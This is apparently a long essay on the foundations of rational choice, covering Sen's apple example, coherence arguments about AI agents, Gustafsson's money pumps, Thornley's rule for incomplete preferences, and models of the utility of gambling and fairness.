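Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, attacks the whole idea. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, set out his best-known example. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket (y) or nothing (x), and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple (z), she would have taken y. So

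C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

She chooses y from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which breaks condition α. She also breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing x over y on one occasion and y over x on another when both are available each time. No ranking of x, y and z could produce both choices, because the smaller menu requires x ≻ y and the larger one requires y ≿ x. Yet her behaviour is easy to understand, because she likes apples and doesn't want to deprive anyone else.

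Now suppose another guest makes the same two choices, but has never heard of the rule about last apples and wants only to eat as much fruit as he can. His choices do look muddled. The two choice functions are identical, so nothing in them can explain why we judge the guests differently. Sen concludes that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", and that we can't tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something external to it, such as objectives, values or norms. In a later chapter, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he argues that it is.

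One response is to describe the guest's options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are then different options, so only x appears on both menus and the guest's choices don't violate condition α. That description is accurate for this guest, but as a general method it has the same defect as Shah's construction. If every option includes a description of its menu, no option ever appears on two menus, and nobody can violate condition α.

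Another of Sen's examples seems easier to reconcile with coherent preferences. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain that the guest learns something about the house from the longer menu. Tea is an option, and its outcome could be tea in a house where people use cocaine or tea in a house where they don't. Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 0 and 1, staying at home has a utility of 0.6, and the guest initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that people in the house use cocaine. Tea then has an expected utility of 0.95, so she goes. Once she hears the longer menu, tea has an expected utility of 0, so she stays at home. The theory explains both choices without redescribing any outcome, so the example is a problem only for a theorist who confuses options with outcomes.

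The apple case is harder because the guest learns nothing from seeing that only one apple is left. Bossert and Suzumura keep the options as they are and add a norm, which is a set of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the agent must not choose from it. The rule against taking the last apple is the single pair ({x, y}, y). Bossert and Suzumura require only that the chosen option be at least as good as every option the norm permits. The norm permits only x from the smaller menu, so the guest's choice of x there no longer implies that she prefers it to y. A ranking with y at the top now explains all her choices.

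This works well when we know the norm. But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on what a norm can be, so a theorist who could invent one after seeing the choices could rationalise any choice function. For each menu, the invented norm would forbid every option the agent didn't choose. An agent who was indifferent between all the options would then satisfy the modified condition. So the theory has content only if the evidence for the norm comes from somewhere other than the choices, as Sen had claimed.

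Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, splits Sen's claim into a negative part, that no formal condition on choices is binding without exception, and a positive part, that such a condition is binding only given certain assumptions about preference. Baccelli questions the negative part but thinks that a close look at the puzzling choices Sen describes strengthens the positive one. The positive part seems the right one to keep, because condition α is a reasonable demand on someone who ranks the options on the list and cares about nothing else, but not on the polite guest.

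### Were the outcomes badly chosen?

Wentworth and Lorell answer the charge of triviality by saying that the question is whether a system maximises utility over some *specific* things, not whether it maximises the utility of something or other. They compare this to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, but in a region without charges, only certain fields are possible. Likewise, coherence restricts what an agent does at times and places that it doesn't care about for their own sake, while it is working towards something further off.

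On this view, Shah's construction fails to make coherence trivial because it has the agent care about things at every point in history, and an agent that makes long-term plans can't be like that. If an agent reliably steers towards some distant result, its choices along the way have to fit together as the theorem describes.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post objected that the theorem assumes final states have values that the agent tries to maximise, whereas coherence theorems usually start from preferences and derive the values. The commenter also objected that the argument works only if we restrict attention to some interesting set of resources, since otherwise we could redescribe any short-sighted agent as a long-term planner. Wentworth replied that the theorem needs no notion of resources, only a notion of space and time that gives "far away" a meaning. The commenter answered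 that the freedom to redescribe was more general, since we could take any system, find its effects on some distant region, and describe that region so that those effects count as the goal.

Wentworth's restriction to distant states partly answers the worry by excluding rewards for each step, but it leaves open how finely to divide those states. If a diary that nobody can alter records every evening, the final state includes the route, and the woman's choice to go to the gym from home is optimal again. Whether to count the diary's contents depends on whether she cares about them. Some proposals limit which differences between outcomes may count, but they don't follow from the coherence theorems.

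A trivial result can be a sign of a bad list of outcomes, and a theorist with an independent reason for a particular list can get substantial results. A doctor who cares about fitness has such a reason, and so does an engineer who has built a machine for a task. But a coherence argument is supposed to show that the agent does worse by *its own* standards, so the list has to match what the agent cares about, and someone has to find out what that is.

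### What the agent actually prefers

Grace thinks that coherence depends on an agent's behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs it really has. An observer may therefore be able to find a utility function that fits the twitching creature's behaviour even if the creature isn't coherent. If the creature has other preferences, and is twitching because they conflict, then it has a reason to change, and changing will probably alter what it does.

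Her more realistic example is a software assistant that shops for a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week for a membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it could have had for $5. It might have wanted exactly this series of transactions, or it might enjoy saying yes. But if it wants its owner to have money and a membership, preferably a good one, and weighs these wants differently in different comparisons, then it has wasted money by its own standards.

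Grace also imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. She adds that coherence can matter by making some behaviour more likely, even if it makes none impossible. She doesn't claim that the pressure towards coherence is strong, and she notes that humans have persisted in some well-known inconsistencies about gambles for a very long time.

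Wentworth and Lorell take almost the opposite view, that coherence concerns revealed preferences, which an agent's choices determine, and that any other preferences it may have are a separate matter. This is why they need to restrict the outcomes, while Grace can let them be as detailed as the agent's own preferences make them.

In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo replied that Grace hasn't said what these internal preferences are. The closest she comes is a footnote suggesting that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behaviour, so Ngo thinks Shah's objection applies to it too. He compares expected utility to the "health points" of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, and real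 people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a person has some number of health points. Ngo says he doesn't know what it means to claim that agents with goals have a reason to become expected utility maximisers. He doesn't say that the claim is false.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a working theory of health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed about that use, but worried that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would find it harder to understand how a healthy liver works.

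In his reply to Grace, Shah still accepted the argument from coherence if we start by assuming that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. He objected to people who left out that assumption and tried to derive goals from intelligence by mathematics alone. Grace then suggested that coherence might turn agents with weak or conflicting goals into agents with strong ones, without giving goals to agents that had none, and Shah broadly agreed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary written after this exchange, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

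Ngo is right about the footnote, and looking at a wider range of circumstances wouldn't help, because a policy already covers what the agent would do in every circumstance, and Shah's function fits the whole policy. That includes tests such as closing the road to the sea to see which of the two couples' cars moves. But the function is absurdly complicated as an account of what anyone wants, and we often have other evidence. We can ask the dinner guest whether she would have taken the apple if there had been another, or ask the traveller whether she wanted a round trip and see whether she is annoyed when someone points out that she spent $150 to get back to San Francisco. People can be wrong about what they want, and they can make up an excuse once they see the problem, but their answers are still evidence that doesn't come from the choices under test, and nobody has a comparable method for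 the twitching creature.

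## What do money pumps assume about outcomes between trades?

The traveller who spends $150 to get back to San Francisco has wasted her money only if she values being back there no more than never having left. Money pumps rely on assumptions like this because they compare what an agent holds after trading with what she held before. If the trading changes what an item is worth to her, she may not have lost anything.

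### Three contracts and a dean

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955, in which a university dean has three contracts for a new recruit. Contract A would make her a full professor at $5,000, B an associate professor at $5,500, and C an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because each higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A because a $1,000 difference in salary matters more to her than the difference in rank.

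She starts with A. She pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

The assumptions are easier to see if we write the money into the outcomes. Let A − 20 stand for contract A with $20 less in her pocket, and so on. She holds A, then C − 20, then B − 40, then A − 60. To accept every trade, she must have the preferences

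C − 20 ≻ A, B − 40 ≻ C − 20 and A − 60 ≻ B − 40,

and for the result to be a loss, she must also prefer A to A − 60. None of these follows from her original three preferences alone.

Every trade requires that a slightly worse version of the new contract is still better than the old one. Gustafsson uses the word "souring" for a version of X that is certain to be worse in some respect the agent cares about and is otherwise just like X. He assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers some souring of X to Y. In other words, a preference always has some margin, and the fee has to fit inside it. Someone who preferred B to C but wouldn't give up a cent to get it would escape the pump. (The fee needn't be money, and there is nothing irrational about giving money away if you don't care how much you have. If the agent cares only about things that come in whole units, the exploiter can charge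 her a small chance of losing one.)

The later trades also work only if the earlier ones haven't changed how she ranks the contracts. By the time the dean offers her A again, she has given it up once and paid him twice. She might have got used to the idea of a lower rank, or be too angry to give him another $20.

Finally, the contract she gets back must be the same outcome as the one she gave away, apart from the money. If she enjoys haggling and thinks the afternoon was worth $60, then A − 60 with the haggling is no worse than A without it. A theorist could then split contract A into "A, never given up" and "A, given up and bought back", and the pump would no longer show a loss.

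### Does an arrow mean a preference or a move?

The recruit also has to accept each trade without thinking about the next one. nostalgebraist argues in *a confusion about preference orderings* that this is the real cause of the loss.

People often draw preferences as a diagram of states joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to C means that the agent prefers C to A. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist stipulates that the states include everything the agent cares about. He points out that people also tend to read the arrow as showing that the agent will move from A to C if it can, and never from C to A.

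These readings differ even when the preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose an agent likes C best, then A, then B. It is in A and can reach C only by going through B. Someone with a tolerable job might be in this position if she could get a better one only after a miserable year of training. The agent should go to B in order to reach C, even though it prefers A to B.

So we have to choose whether the arrows show the agent's preferences or what it does once it has planned its route. If they show preferences, a sensible agent will sometimes move against them. If they show what it does, we can't draw them until we know which moves are available. nostalgebraist favours letting them show preferences, because otherwise an agent that thought of a new scheme would count as having changed what it wants.

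An agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C can trade its way around the loop. If the states include everything it cares about, it has lost nothing when it gets back to A, because it is in the same state as before. If it also cares about money, the states have to include money. If each trade costs a dollar, it goes from A with $10 to B with $9, then C with $8, then A with $7. It would prefer A with $10 to A with $7, but it can't go back because no trade returns the $3.

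That is a fact about the world, and an agent that can plan will take it into account and stop before completing the cycle. Without planning, an agent will lose its money, but it would also stay in A forever in the example without a cycle. nostalgebraist concludes that the agent's stupid behavior comes from our assumption that it is stupid, not from the cycle.

He isn't defending cyclic preferences, and he doesn't know where a planning agent that had them would stop. In a footnote, he wonders whether we can even define planning for such an agent, since it has no overall ranking of states to plan by. He says this might be the real reason to avoid cycles, but it is a different objection from the money pump.

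A commenter on the essay made the related point that if someone with cyclic preferences has to pick one of A, B and C, she will want to change her answer whichever she picks. This objection involves no trades, so it needs no assumptions about what happens between them. It does assume that she may pick an option only if she prefers no other to it. Gustafsson discusses a weaker rule that would let her pick any of the three.

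### Paying the dean to stop

Gustafsson agrees that the ordinary pump fails against an agent with foresight. He also thinks that a pump is convincing only if the agent knows all the offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that you are irrational. An agent who knows the offers can use backward induction: she works out what she would do at the last choice, uses that to decide what to do at the choice before it, and so on back to the start.

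Suppose the recruit knows about all three exchanges. She would accept the last one, because she prefers A − 60 to B − 40. So if she accepts the second, she will end up with A − 60, and if she refuses it, she will keep C − 20. She prefers C − 20 to A, and so presumably to A − 60 as well, so she will refuse. The first exchange will leave her with C − 20, and she accepts it. She has paid $20 for a contract she prefers to the one she had, and the dean gets nothing more.

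Gustafsson's answer is to rearrange the offers. In his Upfront Money Pump, she starts with A again, and the dean tells her what he is going to do:

1. He will let her pay $20 to keep A, and then make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer to exchange A for C, free of charge.

At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the offer before, she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. When the dean asks for $20, she is therefore choosing between A − 20 and B, and she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by saying no three times. Foresight doesn't save her, because she is paying to prevent trades that she knows she would make.

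A longer series of the same kind can cost her more than a million dollars if her preferences stay the same when every outcome comes with a little more money. Gustafsson also considers the objection that she shouldn't trust her later judgement at a point she could reach only by choosing irrationally. His argument doesn't depend on that trust because, by backward induction, she should pay at once, which ends the series.

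It might seem sensible for her to pay, given that she can't stop herself from trading later, and Gustafsson accepts this. He instead criticises her preferences, which are why she can't count on keeping A.

This is a good reply to the claim that only agents who can't plan lose money. It also assumes nothing about an item that comes back, because the agent never gives up A. But it still assumes that A − 20 is just contract A with $20 less. Suppose she hates being cheated, and would rather have B than "A − 20, when I could have kept A for nothing". Gustafsson's final outcomes include everything the agent cares about, so this resentment seems to belong in them, and she would refuse to pay.

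Gustafsson responds that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. He argues that the recruit can foresee that she won't end up with A for nothing, so she should treat that possibility as already lost, like money she has spent and can't get back. He acknowledges that this response departs from a purely formal theory, because it restricts what an agent may rationally prefer. The pump therefore shows that a recruit who cares only about rank and money does badly by her own standards. If she also minds the dean cheating her, the case against her depends on Gustafsson's view of what she may rationally care about.

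### Tickets for a shirt

Another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay thought he had confused matters by treating outcomes as states of the world at a particular time. Strictly speaking, the commenter said, an agent's preferences are about complete world-histories. "You get $10" and "You lose $5" are simplifications we can use when nothing else about the history affects the agent's ranking. An agent that happily goes round the loop forever, even if it pays each time, just likes that kind of history, and its preferences may be coherent.

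The commenter agreed that money pumps then need substantial assumptions. The agent must still prefer a slightly worse version of A to C, the idea of trading one outcome for another must make sense, and past trades must not affect what the agent wants now.

nostalgebraist didn't accept this account. If decision theory were only about complete histories, he replied, money pumps would be a simple misunderstanding of the subject, yet decision theorists take them seriously. Nobody ever has to choose between two complete specifications of the rest of their life. If he did have to, he would work out his answer from his preferences about the events in each, and those are the preferences that he actually has.

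He also thought that a theory of complete histories would have almost no content. A person's wants could change senselessly from one moment to the next without violating any condition, because everything that happens is hidden inside a label like "A". He called what remained "dull, trivial, and unmotivated mathematics". (The construction that makes any policy optimal takes advantage of the same freedom.)

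The commenter answered with the example of someone who likes to wear a red shirt on weekdays and a green one at weekends, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Monday and every Saturday. Nobody is exploiting her, because she pays to wear the shirt she likes that day. Now suppose that for weekdays she also prefers yellow to red and green to yellow, while still preferring red to green. She has a ticket for a red shirt to wear next Monday. She exchanges it for a yellow shirt ticket, exchanges that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red one back. If she cares only about her money and which colour she wears on which day, she would have been better off making no trades.

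This example works because all the trading is over before Monday. She never wears the yellow shirt or the green one, so she can't have been paying for a pleasant week of variety, as the traveller might have paid for a trip. The ticket she gets back is for the same shirt on the same day. We only have to assume that she doesn't care about having swapped tickets. (With foresight she would stop before the last trade, so an exploiter would do better to use the tickets in an Upfront Money Pump.)

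The outcomes here are still large sets of histories. The commenter argued that a person is indifferent to most of what a history contains. If she gets $100, she doesn't care what state the universe was in five billion years ago, so we can treat histories that differ only in that respect as the same outcome. This seems right, and it shows that a theory of histories can allow for money pumps. But it also supports part of what nostalgebraist said, because the theory gets its content from facts about what the agent doesn't care about, and we have to learn those facts from outside the theory.

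### A draw between the trades

In the money pump for independence, a random draw takes place between the choices. The person in the earlier example prefers $1 million for certain (A) to a coin toss for $3 million or nothing (B), but reverses that preference when each is combined with the same chance of getting nothing (C). Suppose this chance is one in two, so she prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C.

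An agent who doesn't look ahead has a ticket that gives her A if a first coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An exploiter offers to change A to B on the ticket for $100, and she accepts. If the coin lands heads, he then offers to swap her B for A for another $100. She accepts again because she prefers A to B. She ends up with $1 million minus $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Her original ticket would have given her the same prizes without the fees.

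An agent with foresight would refuse the first trade. She can see that she will change B back to A if the coin lands heads, so the new ticket amounts to the old one with fees added.

Gustafsson therefore starts her with the other ticket, which gives her B on heads and nothing on tails. Before the toss, she can pay $100 to prevent further offers. If she doesn't pay and the coin lands heads, the exploiter will offer to swap her B for A for free. The table lists her possible plans, with the one she likes best at the top.

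| Plan | First coin lands heads | First coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, and refuse the exchange | B | Nothing |
| Pay $100 before the toss | B, less $100 | Nothing, less $100 |
| Don't pay, and accept the exchange | $1 million | Nothing |

She would like to follow the top plan, but she knows that if the coin lands heads, she will want the certain million and accept the exchange. If she doesn't pay, she will end up following the bottom plan, so she pays. However the coins land, she is $100 worse off than under the top plan.

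This pump assumes that B after the draw is the same as B before it. She preferred A to B when there was no first coin, and the exploiter relies on her having the same preference once the coin has landed heads. Gustafsson supports this with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the possibilities an agent can still reach should affect whether a choice is rational. The "nothing" she would have got on tails is no longer possible after the coin lands heads, so it shouldn't matter to her.

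But she might want to go through with the gamble on $3 million, having already risked getting nothing. If so, she will refuse the exchange and has no reason to pay the $100. But then "B, after a risk of getting nothing" and "B, with no such risk" are different outcomes for her, and the same goes for A. Her original preference for A over B doesn't cover the choice she faces after the toss. It also doesn't conflict with her ranking of the tickets, because independence only applies when we mix the *same* two options with a third.

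So if B changes during the draw, the pump fails and she never violated independence. The pump assumes that B stays the same but can't show it, so it applies only to agents for whom B does. B probably does stay the same for many people, who would be glad to take the million once the first coin had landed heads, whatever they had thought about the tickets.

This pump works only on agents who reverse their preference. An agent who preferred A to B but was indifferent between the two tickets would also violate the independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. To extend the argument to her, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity, and his argument for transitivity assumes completeness too.

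### Trading without a preference

Completeness rules out what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. An agent has a gap between two options if she doesn't find either at least as good as the other. A gap differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option needn't create a preference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it, but if you have a gap, you might still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album, even though you would rather have the egg with the dollar than the egg alone.

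The simplest pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested, has two steps. The agent has the egg and can exchange it for the album. If she does, she can then exchange the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference against either trade, so she might make both. She would then have the egg minus a dollar, when she could have kept the egg and the dollar.

But her preferences never require her to trade, so Gustafsson calls this pump non-forcing. He thinks it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because she might stop at the album and leave the exploiter with only an egg.

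Thornley proposes a rule that protects her completely: don't choose an option if you have already turned down one you strictly prefer. Once she has given up the egg for the album, the rule forbids her to take the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. She isn't acting against a preference, because she has none between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes her act against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can use backward induction. Suppose the rule did make her do this when she had turned down X and had to choose between Y and Z. It forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so she has to take Z, although she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options are then worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and not turned X down.

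The recruit in the dean's office can't follow the rule so easily. Suppose she refuses to pay the $20 and then refuses B. When the dean offers her C, the rule forbids her to take it, because she has turned down B and prefers B to C. She keeps A without paying, but only by refusing C, which she prefers to A.

Gustafsson has a stronger pump for incomplete preferences, the Precaution Money Pump. The agent starts with the egg and knows that she will get the following offers, each of which ends the series if she accepts it:

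1. She can pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. If she refuses that, she can exchange the egg for the album.
4. If she refuses that too, she can keep the egg or take the album minus a dollar.

At the last step, she might choose either option. At the third, she should take the album, because refusing it might leave her with the album minus a dollar and can't get her anything she prefers to the album. At the second, her choice is therefore between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might choose either. So at the first step, refusing to pay $1 might leave her with the egg minus $2 and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg without paying.

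Thornley's rule also blocks this pump. If she refuses to pay $1, the rule forbids her to pay $2, and if she refuses the album, it forbids her to take the album minus a dollar. She can refuse the first offer knowing that she will end up with the egg or the album without paying anything.

Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to a plan unless she prefers not to. He doesn't see why departing from the plan would be irrational. At the last step she can no longer have the album at its full value, so it shouldn't matter that she once turned it down. This argument again relies on Decision-Tree Separability, so it depends on whether past trades may count.

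He may be right that nobody is irrational for breaking the rule. But Thornley only needs it to be possible for an agent to follow the rule. He is asking whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and a system that follows the rule can have incomplete ones without losing anything. Gustafsson says that even an agent who is certain how she will break ties later should take precautions, because his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what she expects to do. This is hard to accept, since she would be paying a dollar to avoid a mistake she knows she won't make.

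### Does following the rule change her preferences?

A commenter on Thornley's argument asked how a policy of always choosing the album over the egg minus a dollar differs from coming to prefer the album. The answer matters because, according to Gustafsson, if an agent can escape a pump only by adopting different preferences, something was wrong with the original ones.

Thornley replied that whether adopting the policy amounts to forming a preference depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferring X to Y just means reliably choosing X over Y, then it does. But we might also require that the agent takes opportunities to make X more likely and Y less likely, and an agent can follow the policy without doing that. He added that his claim was only about *strict* preferences, which the rule never requires an agent to change or act against. He also thinks it matters whether money pumps give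 an agent reason to fill every gap in its preferences in advance, or only to settle particular gaps if it meets offers arranged like a pump.

Other commenters argued that an agent that follows the rule will look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Thornley's counterexample is an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for a slightly improved B. If its preferences were complete, the first two trades would suggest it was indifferent between A and B, so it should have wanted the improved B. The rule allows all three choices because A isn't worse than anything the agent has turned down. A critic replied that an agent might like A best and have reached it indirectly.

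That is possible, but only because the critic was looking at a single sequence of choices. We could also offer the agent A or B on other occasions, when it hasn't turned anything down. If it likes A best, it will choose A every time, whereas an agent with a gap might choose either. We can test the owner of the egg in the same way. If she has come to prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, she will choose the album even if she has never owned the egg, but she might not if she is only following Thornley's rule.

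By this test, she hasn't changed her preferences between the album and the egg minus a dollar. But one commenter suggested that her second choice involves more than those two things, because she has also just given up the egg and someone is trying to cheat her. If the outcomes include these facts, she does prefer "the album, having given up the egg" to "the egg minus a dollar, having given up the egg". So whether the rule gives her a new preference depends on whether we include past trades when we describe an outcome, and the pump works only if we leave them out.

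## What happens when an agent values the lottery itself?

Right after stating their axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether a person might get some utility, positive or negative, from the mere act of taking a chance. They said they hadn't tried to exclude this, but that nobody could formulate a "specific utility of gambling" within the theory without contradicting it.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u, with nothing added. If we add a bonus for gambling to a lottery's expected utility, the bonus either changes this ranking, which conflicts with the axioms, or has no effect on it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that they had practically defined utility as the thing we may average using probabilities as weights.

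Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that, of their axioms, the reduction of compound lotteries came closest to ruling out a pleasure in gambling. They kept it because it seemed plausible to them, at least until economists had a much more refined psychology. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* points out that elsewhere in their book they suggested that a theorist who wanted to allow for a utility of gambling should give up reduction.

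### A bonus for gambling

An agent might value money linearly and add 1 for any lottery with at least two different prizes. It would value a certain $100 at 100 and an even chance of $100 or $99 at 99.5 + 1 = 100.5. It would therefore prefer the gamble, even though the gamble can't pay more than $100.

This violates independence. The agent prefers $100 to $99. Mixing each half and half with $100 gives $100 for certain in the first case and the gamble in the second, so independence requires the agent to prefer the certain $100.

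The agent also violates continuity. It prefers $100 to $99.50 and $99.50 to $99, so continuity requires some gamble between $100 and $99 to be worse than a certain $99.50. But the agent adds a whole unit to its valuation of any option that involves risk, so it values every such gamble at more than 100, even if the chance of getting the $100 is one in a million.

Suppose the agent has $100 and someone offers to swap it for the gamble, charging a 40-cent fee. After the fee, the gamble pays $99.60 or $98.60, and the agent values it at 99.1 + 1 = 100.1. The agent accepts and ends up with less than $100 however the coin lands. The pumps for cyclic preferences needed several offers, but this one needs a single trade. Foresight doesn't help, because the agent knew everything about the trade when it accepted.

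Now count the thrill as part of the outcome. The agent isn't choosing between amounts of money any more, but between "$100 and no thrill", worth 100, and an even chance of "$99.60 and a thrill", worth 100.6, or "$98.60 and a thrill", worth 99.6. The average of the last two is 100.1, so the agent is maximising expected utility in the ordinary way. It hasn't lost anything by its own standards. It has bought some entertainment, and a diner doesn't think her money wasted because the meal is over. (The theorem would now also require the agent to rank oddities like a certain $100 that comes with the thrill of gambling for it.)

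Whether the agent is happy with the gambles it accepts can depend on whether it applies reduction, which treats a series of gambles as a single gamble. Suppose it starts with $100 and gets ten offers in a row, each to pay 40 cents and then lose another dollar if a coin lands tails. Each offer costs it 90 cents on average and brings a bonus of 1 for the thrill, so it accepts them all. It loses at least $4, and $9 on average. If each toss brings its own bonus, the series is worth 91 + 10 = 101, and the agent has done well. But if it applies reduction, the series brings only one bonus and is worth 91 + 1 = 92, so the agent would have turned it down as a package even though it accepts the offers one at a time.

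The bonus only matters when the stakes are small. This agent would still refuse to swap $100 for an even chance of $100 or $50, which it values at 76. In *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959) tried to measure this sort of extra value, reasoning that a gambler may want more than money.

### Fishburn's model and the cost of dominance

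A theorist who wants to keep money as the outcome can try to build the bonus into the formula instead, but has to limit what the bonus can depend on. If its size can depend on both options the agent is comparing, we can choose a bonus for each pair that yields the choice the agent made. The model then fits every pattern of choice, including cycles. This is Shah's problem again, except that the bonus is adjustable instead of the outcome.

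In *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling*, Fishburn (1980) proposed a stricter version. A single utility function represents the agent's preferences among sure things, and its expected values represent the agent's preferences among gambles. When the agent compares a gamble with a sure thing, the model adds a term for the utility of gambling to the gamble's expected utility.

Enrico Diecidue, Ulrich Schmidt and Peter Wakker generalised this in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (2004). In their model, an agent values a sure outcome x at v(x), but values a gamble at the expected value of a different function, u. The agent with the bonus has v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1. An agent fits the model if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy independence whenever all the lotteries involved are real gambles, and satisfy an adjusted version of continuity. Such an agent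 departs from expected utility only when one of the options is a sure outcome, and this is enough to produce the choices that Maurice Allais used against independence. Fishburn's model is the special case in which u and v put the outcomes in the same order.

Stochastic dominance requires that replacing one of a lottery's prizes with a better one never makes the lottery worse. In their main result, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker prove that an agent in their model satisfies this condition only if it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, with no special attitude to gambling.

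The proof compares an outcome x with a gamble that gives a better outcome y with a tiny probability and x otherwise. By dominance, the gamble is at least as good as getting x for certain, so its expected u is at least v(x). As the probability of y shrinks to zero, the gamble's expected u approaches u(x), so u(x) can't be lower than v(x). The same argument with a worse outcome in place of y shows that u(x) can't be higher than v(x). So u(x) and v(x) are equal, except perhaps when x is the best or worst outcome, and there we can set them equal without changing any preference.

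Their example comes from roulette. Some gamblers bet the same amount on both odd and even. If the ball lands on 1 to 36, one bet wins what the other loses, but if it lands on 0, both lose. With $5 on each, the gambler has a 36 in 37 chance of breaking even and a 1 in 37 chance of losing $10. Not betting is better in money terms, since it can't turn out worse and might turn out better. But the agent with the bonus values the pair of bets at 1 − 10/37, or about 0.73, and values not betting at 0, so it bets. It would stop only if the stake on each side reached $18.50.

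Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker suggest that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen this clash when they wrote about a contradiction. That is possible, but the original passage refers to the definition of utility and doesn't mention dominance.

An agent can also keep dominance and give up transitivity. Consider someone who dislikes gambling, with v(x) = x and u(x) = x − 1. She prefers $100 for certain (worth 100) to an even chance of $90 or $111 (worth 99.5). She prefers that gamble to an even chance of $100.20 or $100.40 (worth 99.3). But both prizes in the last gamble are easily seen to be better than $100, and if she notices this, she will choose it over the certain $100. Her preferences then form a cycle. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker think this plausibly describes people who gamble or avoid gambling by rule of thumb, but override the rule when it gives a plainly bad answer.

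Assuming that rationality requires dominance, they conclude that their model doesn't describe rational preferences. They make an exception for cases where risk has a real disadvantage. If the parties must sign a contract before they can gamble, or if a winner must wait to use the prize, an agent such as the buyer waiting to build her laboratory may sensibly prefer a sure thing to a gamble whose prizes are all slightly better.

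These exceptions seem to weaken the conclusion considerably. If a month's wait can justify choosing the "dominated" option, that is because the wait matters to the buyer and the list of prizes omits it. The same is true of any thrill from gambling. Someone who enjoys roulette has a better evening playing and breaking even than not playing, though the money is the same. The theorem shows only that an agent can't have a special attitude to gambling and also satisfy dominance over a list of prizes that omits the gambling.

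### The mother and the coin

A thrill is a feeling, and we can add feelings to a list of outcomes without much trouble. Fairness is harder to add, because someone can value a fair draw without enjoying it.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected, on grounds of fairness, to Harsanyi's use of the expected utility axioms for choices made on behalf of a whole society. If only one of two people can have a benefit, it may not matter which of them gets it. Diamond thought a society should still prefer tossing a coin to giving the benefit to either person outright, because the toss gives both a fair chance.

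*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) illustrates this with a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either, and she prefers a fair coin to a biased one.

No utility function over the two outcomes "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it" can represent her preferences, because the two outcomes must have the same utility, and so must any lottery between them. The conflict also follows directly from independence. She prefers the fair toss to giving Benjamin the treat. If we mix each of these half and half with giving it to Abigail, the fair toss becomes a lottery that favours Abigail by three to one, and giving it to Benjamin becomes a fair toss. By independence, she should prefer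 the lottery that favours Abigail to the fair toss, but she prefers the fair toss.

In Machina's story, Abigail wins the coin toss. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she agreed, she would be in the same position after the next toss, whoever won. If each toss cost her a cent, she would keep paying and never hand over the treat.

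She will refuse and tell Benjamin that he has had his chance. Machina explains her refusal by arguing that a risk someone has already run still matters, even if the possible outcome didn't happen. Benjamin had a real chance of winning, and he has used it up. The mother wanted a toss in order to settle the matter fairly, and the toss did that.

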